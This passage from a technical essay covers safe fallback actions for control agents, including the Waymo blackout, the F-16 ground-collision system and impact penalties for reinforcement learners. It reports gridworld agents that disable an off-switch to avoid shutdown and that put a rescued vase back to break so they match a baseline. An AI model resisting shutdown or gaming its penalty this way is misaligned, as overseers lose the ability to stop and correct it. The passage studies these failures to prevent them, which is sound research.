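where x is the error now, u is the input and x′ is the error one step later. With zero input, an error of 1 grows to 6.2 in ten steps and to 38 in twenty.

Repeating the last command is no better. A constant input of −0.2 would keep the error at exactly 1, but if a gust of wind raises it to 1.1, the extra 0.1 also grows by 20% per step. To keep the error small, the input has to respond to it. With u = −0.7·x, the error halves at every step. A hovering drone similarly corrects its motor speeds many times a second, so its null action is a controller and not a single command.

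An agent in such a system also can't do nothing for too long if it is to recover. Suppose the input can't exceed 1 in either direction. The strongest correction then reduces the error only if 1.2·x − 1 is less than x, so x must be below 5. With zero input, an error of 1 passes 5 at the ninth step, so the agent can recover after doing nothing for eight steps but not after nine.

If the multiplier were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the same error would shrink to 0.11 in ten steps without any input, and sending zero would be safe.

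### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and waited for an answer.

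Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that these requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

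*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters and public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself, but also says that staff were too busy to report every incident.

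Waiting for confirmation is nearly harmless for one car if a person answers within seconds. During the blackout, many cars became uncertain at the same time and for the same reason. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a blackout raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request spends five minutes in the queue. A test with a single car would not reveal the backlog, because its requests would be answered quickly.

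Stopped cars can also block each other, as Smith, a law professor, noticed among some robotaxis in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Smith also questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane is an adequate fallback. In the standard vocabulary of automated driving, the state a car should reach when it cannot continue is called a minimal risk condition, and Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a system arguably belongs one level lower on the scale of automation if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

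### What changed after the blackout

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also alerts staff so that they can respond sooner.

These changes make the cars stop less often. Regulators have concentrated on moving stopped cars out of the way. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A state law taking effect in July 2028 will require companies to let emergency officials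 shut down or move cars remotely. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a company can be fined up to $10,000 for a car that blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

Robotaxis contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for Waymo's cars had not worked as designed. Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis off the streets during big events could help in the short term but was not a permanent solution, because hospital staff and others still have to get to work. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued in Insurance Journal's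 *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

A company can also take some cars off the road before conditions become difficult. When a storm approached on 18 November 2026, Waymo cut its fleet in advance and then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes.

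Driverless cars can also keep going when they should stop. Earlier that month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a closed construction zone. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) also reports the company's own safety figures, which show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The cars' tendency to stop may be part of the reason, but the figures don't isolate its effect, and a count of crashes leaves out harms such as a delayed ambulance. Making cars more likely to proceed is therefore not a general remedy. They have to distinguish a dark junction, which they should cross, from a closed lane, which they should stay out of.

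### Robots that fall without power

The emergency stop on a factory arm can cut the power to its motors because brakes then hold the joints. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power can make it fall. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, over 3,000 times the 0.13 joules that correspond to the force limit for a clamped hand.

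Freezing a robot's joints is safe only in some positions, so the same command can be safe at one moment and cause a fall half a step later. A robot standing on two flat feet may stay up, but one that freezes in mid-step can topple. In a simple model, the robot pivots stiffly about the edge of its foot with its mass concentrated 0.9 m above the ground. If it starts at rest, 1 degree past its balance point, it is about 14 degrees past it one second later.

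ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The text is a committee draft (stage 30.20) that the committee's members are reviewing. It still has to pass a wider vote before publication, so its requirements may change. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

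The draft applies only where the public has no free access, so it would not cover a humanoid helper in a home. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a supplier that takes part in the working group, describes the central problem as designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability. A robot could, for example, kneel or sit down before it cuts its power. But this requires a working controller, enough power and free space, and a fault may have taken away any of these.

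### The late, hard pull-up of the F-16

When a fighter jet is diving towards the ground, the safe response is a forceful manoeuvre. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of normal gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

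A gentler pull-up needs much more height. A jet that flies at speed v and pulls up with a net acceleration a follows a circle of radius v²/a. From a dive at angle θ, it therefore loses a height of

(v²/a)·(1 − cos θ)

before it is level. A 5 g pull leaves a net acceleration of about 4 g after gravity. The table is for a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s and ignores the time needed to roll.

| Strength of the pull-up | Height lost | Latest start before impact |
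|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 1,870 m | 10.6 seconds |
| 3 g | 930 m | 5.3 seconds |
| 5 g | 470 m | 2.6 seconds |

At 1,000 m above the ground, a 2 g pull would end in a crash, while a 5 g pull would leave more than 500 m to spare. A system limited to 2 g would have to intervene more than ten seconds before impact, when the pilot may be diving on purpose. A 5 g pull lets the system wait until the pilot almost certainly needs help.

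The system's design criteria reflect this. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system may act only if it is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because, as the FAA VAIL Project explains, pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. Unneeded pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot. The first criterion also limits how hard the system pulls up. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the system may not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, so it pulls hard but not as hard as possible.

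Engineers measured how late the system acted by the available reaction time, how much longer it could have waited and still avoided the ground. Skoog planned to begin the test runs with at least four seconds of available reaction time and to reduce this to no less than 1.5 seconds. By the end of testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

In 2016 a jet's automatic recovery system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor could only shout over the radio as the jet fell from about 5 km to below 1,350 m. Shapiro reports that the student was less than four seconds from death when the jet pulled itself up. Leaving the controls alone or correcting gently would have been fatal.

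The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. By December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch put the totals at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s or more, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both counts come from the system's developers, and each save involves a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

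Auto GCAS also has a null action, which is to leave the pilot in control. That is usually safe because the pilot is a capable controller. An agent without a pilot would need another controller in that role.

### When a stop is the better default

There is still a strong case for stopping, because a stop can be very simple, whereas a fallback controller may depend on the same sensors and models that have just become unreliable. A drone that hovers by satellite navigation drifts if it loses the signal, and a car can pull over only if it recognises a safe place. Auto GCAS needs an accurate terrain map and a good estimate of the jet's position. Designers can also test a stop much more thoroughly than a controller that must handle every possible situation.

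Stopping is therefore the better default for a machine that is stable at rest and whose motion nobody depends on. An arm that is bolted to the floor, has brakes and holds nothing loses only time when it stops, as does a warehouse robot in an empty aisle. If a network failure stops 200 such robots at once, they may block each other, but the result is probably a late delivery, not an injury. However, if the bolted arm has trapped someone's hand, it should not simply lock its joints, because that person needs it to move.

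If stopping is unsafe, the agent can first move to a state where stopping is safe. A walking robot can put both feet down, a drone can land, and a car can turn into a side street before it reaches a junction it may not be able to cross. These moves take time and may require large actions. In an unstable system, the agent has to begin them before its deadline passes, when it may still have only weak evidence that anything is wrong.

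## Can measures of low impact be defined for continuous actions?

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Researchers developed the two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, for agents that move one square at a time on a grid. A designer can rewrite both measures for continuous actions, such as forces and speeds. Attainable utility preservation then becomes a penalty on the size of an action, weighted by how much the action can affect. But the rewritten measures have new problems, and nobody seems to have tested them on an agent with continuous actions.

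### Relative reachability

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward says nothing about vases. Designers can't list every such accident in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore penalise the agent for losing options. At each step the agent receives

r − λ·d(s; s′),

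where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the two differ and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The measure d depends on reachability. If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y, then R(x; y) = γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, distance stops mattering and R is the probability that the agent can ever get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z:

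d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

A room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With γ = 1, an agent that breaks one vase loses access to two of the four states, so d is 0.5. If it breaks both, d is 0.75. A simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), is 1 in either case, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

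### Three baselines

The penalty also depends on the state with which the agent compares its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break |
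| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither problem occurred |

The agent put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a change. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided this because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and incurs no penalty.

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two rollouts, which are predictions of how the world would develop if the agent did nothing more. One starts from the state after the agent's action, and the other from the state after inaction.

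Undoing an effect can also be desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the robot receives a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not offset that penalty.

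### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards, which the agent doesn't pursue. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get for that goal after taking action a. With ∅ as the null action, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

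and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ·penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers their values to 4 and 9, so the penalty is 7, or 0.35 after division by 20. With λ = 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.23.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down can improve its prospects for almost every goal by disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

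Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, where the agent could move in four directions or stand still. It had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting back a rescued vase and blocking a pallet. The full method passed all five tests. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed on the switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers, and five were enough in the crate level. With λ above 1, the agent never completed its task.

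### A larger test in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. It earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and side effects are disturbances to green patterns, which don't affect the reward.

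The researchers trained a network to compress the agent's view of the board into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. On one building task, this method cut side effects to 28% of what they were with no penalty. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it cut them to 39%, and the agent earned 11% more reward. On a removal task, it cut them by only about a quarter.

The weight λ had a large effect. The results below are for the easier building task. λ is the final value, which the researchers approached gradually.

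| λ | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest weight, the agent stopped moving.

These agents trained on the same eight levels used to evaluate them. When every episode had a new level, the penalty reduced side effects by at most 22%, compared with 48% on the eight repeated levels. The penalty therefore helped less in unfamiliar surroundings, where an agent most needs caution.

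### States that never recur

A gridworld has a limited number of states, and the agent returns to them often. But a robot measures a cup's position as a real number, and if its movements are even slightly noisy, it has zero chance of putting the cup back in exactly the same position.

The original definitions then fail in opposite ways. The simple measure, 1 − R(s; s′), is 1 after every action, because the robot can never restore the exact baseline state. Relative reachability is 0 after every action, even one that smashes the cup, because the robot already had practically no chance of reaching any particular state and the action cannot reduce that chance further.

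In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues give a version for large state spaces, which accepts states that are merely similar:

R(x; y) = max (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗ·E[exp(−δ(xₜ, y))].

Here δ is a distance between states, xₜ is the state after t steps, and the maximum is over all policies. The exponential is 1 when two states are identical and falls towards 0 as the states get further apart. As γ approaches 1, R becomes the highest similarity the agent can maintain in the long run.

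This version works for real numbers, but the designer has to choose δ. If δ is the cup's distance from its old position in centimetres, a cup 1 mm away scores 0.90 and one 1 cm away scores 0.37. If δ is in metres, a cup 1 cm away scores 0.99, and a smashed cup on the floor 75 cm below still scores 0.47, because δ measures only position. The designer has to add breakage to δ and decide how much distance a crack counts as.

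We can't use physical units to decide how to measure impact. Naiff and Goel recount an argument by Stuart Armstrong about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If we measure impact by the amount of mass displaced, killing every human has a trivial impact compared with shifting those orbits.

Attainable utility preservation doesn't need a distance between states, but its auxiliary rewards play a similar role. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues drew a random reward for each state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many states. In SafeLife, a trained network reduced the image to a single number, so the penalty could not reflect anything that number left out. A random projection of the image did worse than the trained network on most tasks.

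### The penalty for a small step

For continuous actions, attainable utility preservation has a simple approximate form. Let the state x change at the rate

f(x) + g(x)·u,

where f is what the world does by itself, u is the action, and g is how strongly the action moves each part of the state. Let u₀ be the null action. The derivation has three steps:

1. After a short time δt, the state is x + (f + g·u)·δt if the agent acts and x + (f + g·u₀)·δt if it does not. The two differ by g·(u − u₀)·δt.
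2. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, both actions earn practically the same reward during this short step. The difference in Qᵢ therefore comes from the difference in value Vᵢ between the two resulting states.
3. For a small difference, the change in Vᵢ is its gradient ∇Vᵢ, the rate at which it changes with each part of the state, times the difference in state.

The penalty is therefore approximately

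δt · Σ |∇Vᵢ(x)·g(x)·(u − u₀)|.

Tallec and colleagues used the same expansion to show that Q loses its information about actions as steps get shorter.

The formula penalizes an action's magnitude, weighted by what the action can affect. Doubling the push doubles the penalty. A push through empty air receives almost no penalty, while the same push against a cup receives a larger one if the auxiliary goals depend on the cup. The world's own motion, f, cancels out.

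Changing the units of u multiplies its value by some factor and divides g by the same factor, so the penalty stays the same, whereas a safety filter's choice of the nearest safe action can change.

However, some large actions get no penalty. For the arm with seven joints, one auxiliary reward gives one number that depends on a weighted sum of the torques, and the arm can combine large torques so that this sum is zero. With one auxiliary reward, the approximate penalty is zero in six independent directions, and removing all of these directions takes at least seven rewards. More rewards may be hard to use, though. In SafeLife, raising the number of auxiliary rewards from one to eight cut the agent's reward from 30.9 to 0.2, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

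A penalty on losses alone leaves even more actions unpenalized. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with inaction and averages only the negative changes. In the continuous form of this penalty, if pushing one way sets back a given goal, pushing the opposite way incurs no penalty for that goal.

### Shorter steps and constant errors

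Suppose a hand carries a cup at 0.1 m/s, and the value of an auxiliary goal changes by 2 per metre. The difference in Q is 0.02 per step at ten steps a second and 0.002 at a hundred. Either way the penalty adds up to 0.2 per second, so step length wouldn't matter if the agent knew Q exactly.

Errors in a learned Q do not shrink as the step gets smaller. The table is based on the assumption that the error in each difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01.

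| Steps per second | True difference per step | Average measured penalty per step | Measured penalty per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0081 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0080 | 8.0 |

The penalty takes absolute values, so the errors don't cancel. At 1,000 steps a second, the penalty is almost the same for a gentle action as for a strong one. Only the null action has no penalty, since the formula compares it with itself, so the agent has a strong incentive to do nothing. A smooth network would make similar errors for similar actions, so the problem should be less severe for actions very close to the null action.

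The remedy of Tallec and colleagues, learning the advantage divided by the length of the step, applies here too. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) builds on this advantage rate because the rate does not depend on how often the agent acts. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that agents that learn the whole distribution of returns, not just its average, have the same difficulty and need their own rescaling. Researchers are still working on the problem even for ordinary values, and *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) studies when an agent can still learn quickly as its steps get shorter. Turner and colleagues suggested learning the auxiliary advantage over inaction directly, but their reason was to avoid training a separate Q-function.

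Scaling the penalty can also make its total depend on the length of the time step. Turner and colleagues allow the penalty to be divided by the penalty for a mild reference action. For a continuous action, both penalties shrink as the time step gets shorter, but their ratio does not. A one-second push as strong as the reference action then gets a total penalty of 10 at ten steps a second and 100 at a hundred.

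The inaction baseline causes the same kind of growth. After the agent moves a cup aside, the cup's position keeps differing from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 20 over 20 seconds at ten steps a second, and to 200 at a hundred. The designer has to multiply this penalty by the step length, but should not do so with stepwise inaction, where the difference already shrinks as the steps get shorter.

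Short steps also make "doing nothing" a weaker baseline. In the off-switch gridworld, suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step that the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, and the agent using the one-step version of the method did disable the switch. If the steps were a tenth as long and each gave a tenth of the reward, the penalty would be 0.1.

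Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* explains that inaction was meant to be more than waiting for a millisecond and then carrying on. The remedy is to compare two cases: acting and then waiting for several steps, and waiting the whole time. For a robot, the designer should set the waiting period in seconds rather than steps, because nine steps last 0.9 seconds at ten steps a second but only 0.09 seconds at a hundred.

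### Splitting a push into smaller ones

An agent that is penalized for each push separately may reduce its total penalty by pushing more often but less hard, depending on the shape of the penalty function. The table compares one push with an impulse (force times duration) of 1 N·s to ten pushes of 0.1 N·s each.

| Penalty for each push | One large push | Ten small pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Its size | 1 | 1 |
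| The square of its size | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 if it exceeds 0.2 N·s, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0 |

Splitting one large push into n equal smaller ones leaves the total linear penalty unchanged and divides the total squared penalty by n. The threshold penalty is zero once each push is small enough.

The approximate form of attainable utility preservation is linear, so splitting an action into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total penalty. But linear penalties tend to produce all-or-nothing behaviour. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each metre per second of speed, up to 2 m/s, and a penalty of λ for each metre per second. At λ = 0.9 it drives at 2 m/s, and at λ = 1.1 it stands still. If the penalty were λ times the square of its speed, the same change in λ would slow it only from 0.56 to 0.45 m/s. The designer has to choose between a penalty that splitting can't reduce and one that encourages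 moderate actions. This trade-off is weaker when the reward itself levels off, as it does for many tasks.

A measure by Griffin and colleagues (2022), which Naiff and Goel describe, avoids the splitting problem in another way. At each step it penalizes the agent for any increase in its distance from the baseline and credits it for any decrease. Over a whole run, these penalties and credits add up to the discounted distance at the end, however many steps the agent took. An agent that lifts a cup and puts it back gets no net penalty, which seems right. But it also gets none for squeezing someone's hand and letting go, unless the distance includes the injury.

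### A cup near the edge of a table

A cup with a mass of 0.3 kg stands 10 cm from the edge of a table, and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. A hand gives it a quick tap towards the edge and cannot catch it afterwards. A cup that starts at speed v slides a distance of

v² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81).

It reaches the edge if v is at least 0.77 m/s, which takes an impulse of 0.23 N·s.

In this example, relative reachability uses 20 representative states, 19 with the cup at different places on the table and one with it broken on the floor, and γ = 1. Attainable utility preservation uses one auxiliary goal, to have the cup where it is now. Achieving the goal is worth 1, less about 10% for each second it takes the robot, which can move the cup back at 5 cm/s. The penalties below leave out λ.

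| Impulse | What the agent predicts | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | What happens if the friction is really 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 N·s | Slides 1.9 cm | 0 | 0.04 | Slides 2.8 cm |
| 0.20 N·s | Slides 7.6 cm | 0 | 0.15 | Falls |
| 0.22 N·s | Slides 9.1 cm | 0 | 0.18 | Falls |
| 0.24 N·s | Falls | 0.95 | 1 | Falls |

Both measures distinguish taps that push the cup over the edge from taps that don't. A plain penalty on the impulse would not, because it would be only 9% higher for 0.24 N·s than for 0.22 N·s. Relative reachability gives no penalty for a tap that the robot can undo. Attainable utility preservation gives a small one, because bringing the cup back takes time. If opening a drawer were the only auxiliary goal, the attainable utility penalty would be zero in every row.

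The small-step formula assumes that value changes smoothly, so it doesn't hold at the sudden drop at 0.23 N·s. Tallec and colleagues note that an action at such a boundary keeps a noticeable advantage or disadvantage however short the step is. If the hand delivers the 0.24 N·s over ten steps of a millisecond each, the cup could still stop in time after nine of them. The tenth step sends it over the edge and receives nearly the whole penalty. A neural network will probably learn a slope instead of a sharp drop, so it may penalize taps just below the threshold too much and those just above it too little.

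Splitting works differently here because the sliding distance grows with the square of the impulse. Moving the cup 10 cm takes 0.23 N·s in a single tap, but ten separate taps of 1 cm need 0.073 N·s each, or 0.73 N·s in total. A linear penalty on the impulse is therefore about three times as large for the ten taps, while a squared penalty is the same either way. A steady push below 0.88 N doesn't overcome friction, so the cup stays still while a penalty on the impulse keeps rising.

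The last column of the table shows the effect of a wrong estimate. If the tabletop is wet and the friction is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.19 N·s. A tap of 0.20 N·s then breaks the cup, although the agent expected a penalty of only 0 or 0.15. If the friction is 0.4, the threshold is 0.27 N·s, and the agent avoids some taps that would be safe.

Neither measure has a term for epistemic uncertainty, so any caution about friction has to come from the agent's model. If the agent considers frictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 equally likely, it can average the penalty over all three. The relative reachability penalty is then 0 for taps below 0.19 N·s, 0.32 up to 0.23, 0.63 up to 0.27 and 0.95 above that. With many possible values, the penalty rises gradually, as with the pane of glass, and the agent has a reason to tap more gently. An agent that is sure of the wrong friction has no such reason. Naiff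 and Goel consider this dependence on the agent's model as important as the choice of baseline or measure, and they found little research on it.

### Penalties without a null action

The formulas need a null action, and a machine that must keep acting may not have a safe one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee, because doing nothing would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. The car can also be penalised at every step for not crashing. Turner replies that the problem comes from what the agent is assumed to do during the rollout, not from stepwise inaction itself.

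One way to apply that reply to continuous actions is to replace the fixed u₀ with the output of a controller, u₀(x). A car would then be penalized for departing from what a lane-keeping system would do, and a drone for departing from a hover. The small-step formula still holds, but the penalty is only as sensible as the controller. Lindner and colleagues point out that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that must be solved before anyone can use impact measures there.

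Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023), in *Standing Still Is Not an Option*, introduced four baselines for attainable utility preservation that need no null action. They report only small performance losses, but they tested the baselines in gridworlds. More recent work still tends to assume a null action. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents the method with a single designated baseline action.

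### Objections and replies

A common objection is that no good value of λ may exist. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues answer that the agent may jump from doing nothing to causing harm between one value and the next. This can easily happen under a linear penalty, as with the robot that drives at either 0 or 2 m/s. In the SafeLife results the transition was gradual, which supports Turner and colleagues, although a gradual change in the average can hide sudden changes in individual situations.

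Penalties may also make agents worse at their tasks. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the puzzles, Wainwright and Eckersley found that simple impact penalties almost always reduced performance. In one task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it safer. Turner and colleagues reply that this trade-off may hold for perfect policies but not necessarily for learned ones, since their agent earned more reward with the penalty on two of four tasks.

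Lindner and colleagues also object that the amount of change is a poor guide to harm. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. Auxiliary rewards can distinguish the two kinds of waste, but only if the designer already knows what to value, and impact measures were meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

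Chaotic systems are another difficulty. A robot that moves its arm slightly changes the air currents and eventually the weather, so even a gentle action leads to a very different world from the null action. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. By that measure, the arm movement would change the details of the weather but not the chance of a storm. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

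Finally, the auxiliary values describe what the agent itself can achieve. In a 2021 note added to the essay, Turner wrote that he expected the method to work less well when an agent's effects are far away, since a distant accident may not change what the agent can do. The method is therefore better suited to a robot arm on a table, which directly handles the objects it could damage, than to a controller that opens a dam's gates. The controller can open the gates fully without a penalty if flooding a town downstream changes none of its auxiliary values.

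## Can an agent be held to the magnitudes people already use?

Records of the doses, speeds and forces people have chosen show which magnitudes are normal. Designers can use these records to keep an agent close to human practice. Unlike an impact measure, this approach needs no null action, and it guards against doing too little as well as too much. It works fairly well against rewards that favour extreme actions. It is weaker in new situations, because the records don't show what people would do there.

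### Why learned controllers go to extremes

Agents trained by reinforcement learning often use only their largest and smallest commands, which engineers call bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use optimal control theory to explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* Suppose an action a can lie between −1 and 1, and each unit adds b to the agent's future reward. The agent then maximises b·a minus the penalty for the action.

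| Benefit b | Best action if actions are free | If the cost is the size of a | If the cost is a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If actions carry no penalty, the benefit is a straight line, so it is highest at one end of the range, and full force is best even when the benefit is tiny. The two kinds of penalty on actions work like the linear and squared penalties on impact.

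Many standard tasks don't penalize agents for large actions. Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms and replaced the usual policy, which draws actions from a bell curve, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum value for each action. On simulated tasks such as walking and running, the restricted agents generally did as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary agents also learned to use mostly extreme actions on several tasks.

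These scores leave out the wear that constant switching causes in real machines. Designers can add a penalty for large actions, but this can stop an agent from learning. When rewards were rare and actions were penalized, the ordinary agents in two tasks stopped exploring and received no reward. A penalty on size is also lowest at zero, which is the wrong target for a grip or a dose.

### Overrated actions outside the data

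An agent that learns from recordings has another reason to choose extreme actions. Suppose the recordings show people pushing a crate with forces between 10 and 30 N, and the value of a push is 0.4 at 20 N and rises by 0.02 per newton. A network that continues this line estimates the value of a 100 N push as 2. That push would actually break the crate and have a value of −1, but the agent chooses it because it has the highest estimated value.

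The error then spreads to earlier steps. The agent estimates the value of each action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next action. If the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.95, the step before the push gets a value of 1.9. An agent that has only recordings can't correct its estimate by trying the hard push.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error. They trained agents on fixed recordings of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using the method of Lillicrap and colleagues. In one test, two agents learned from identical data, which only one of them had collected by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. When the recordings came from an expert, the agent quickly began to take actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

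Their remedy restricts the agent to actions like the recorded ones. One network learns to propose such actions, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value.

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the agent favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. If the network can represent any set of values, each update lowers an action's value by

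α·(p/d − 1),

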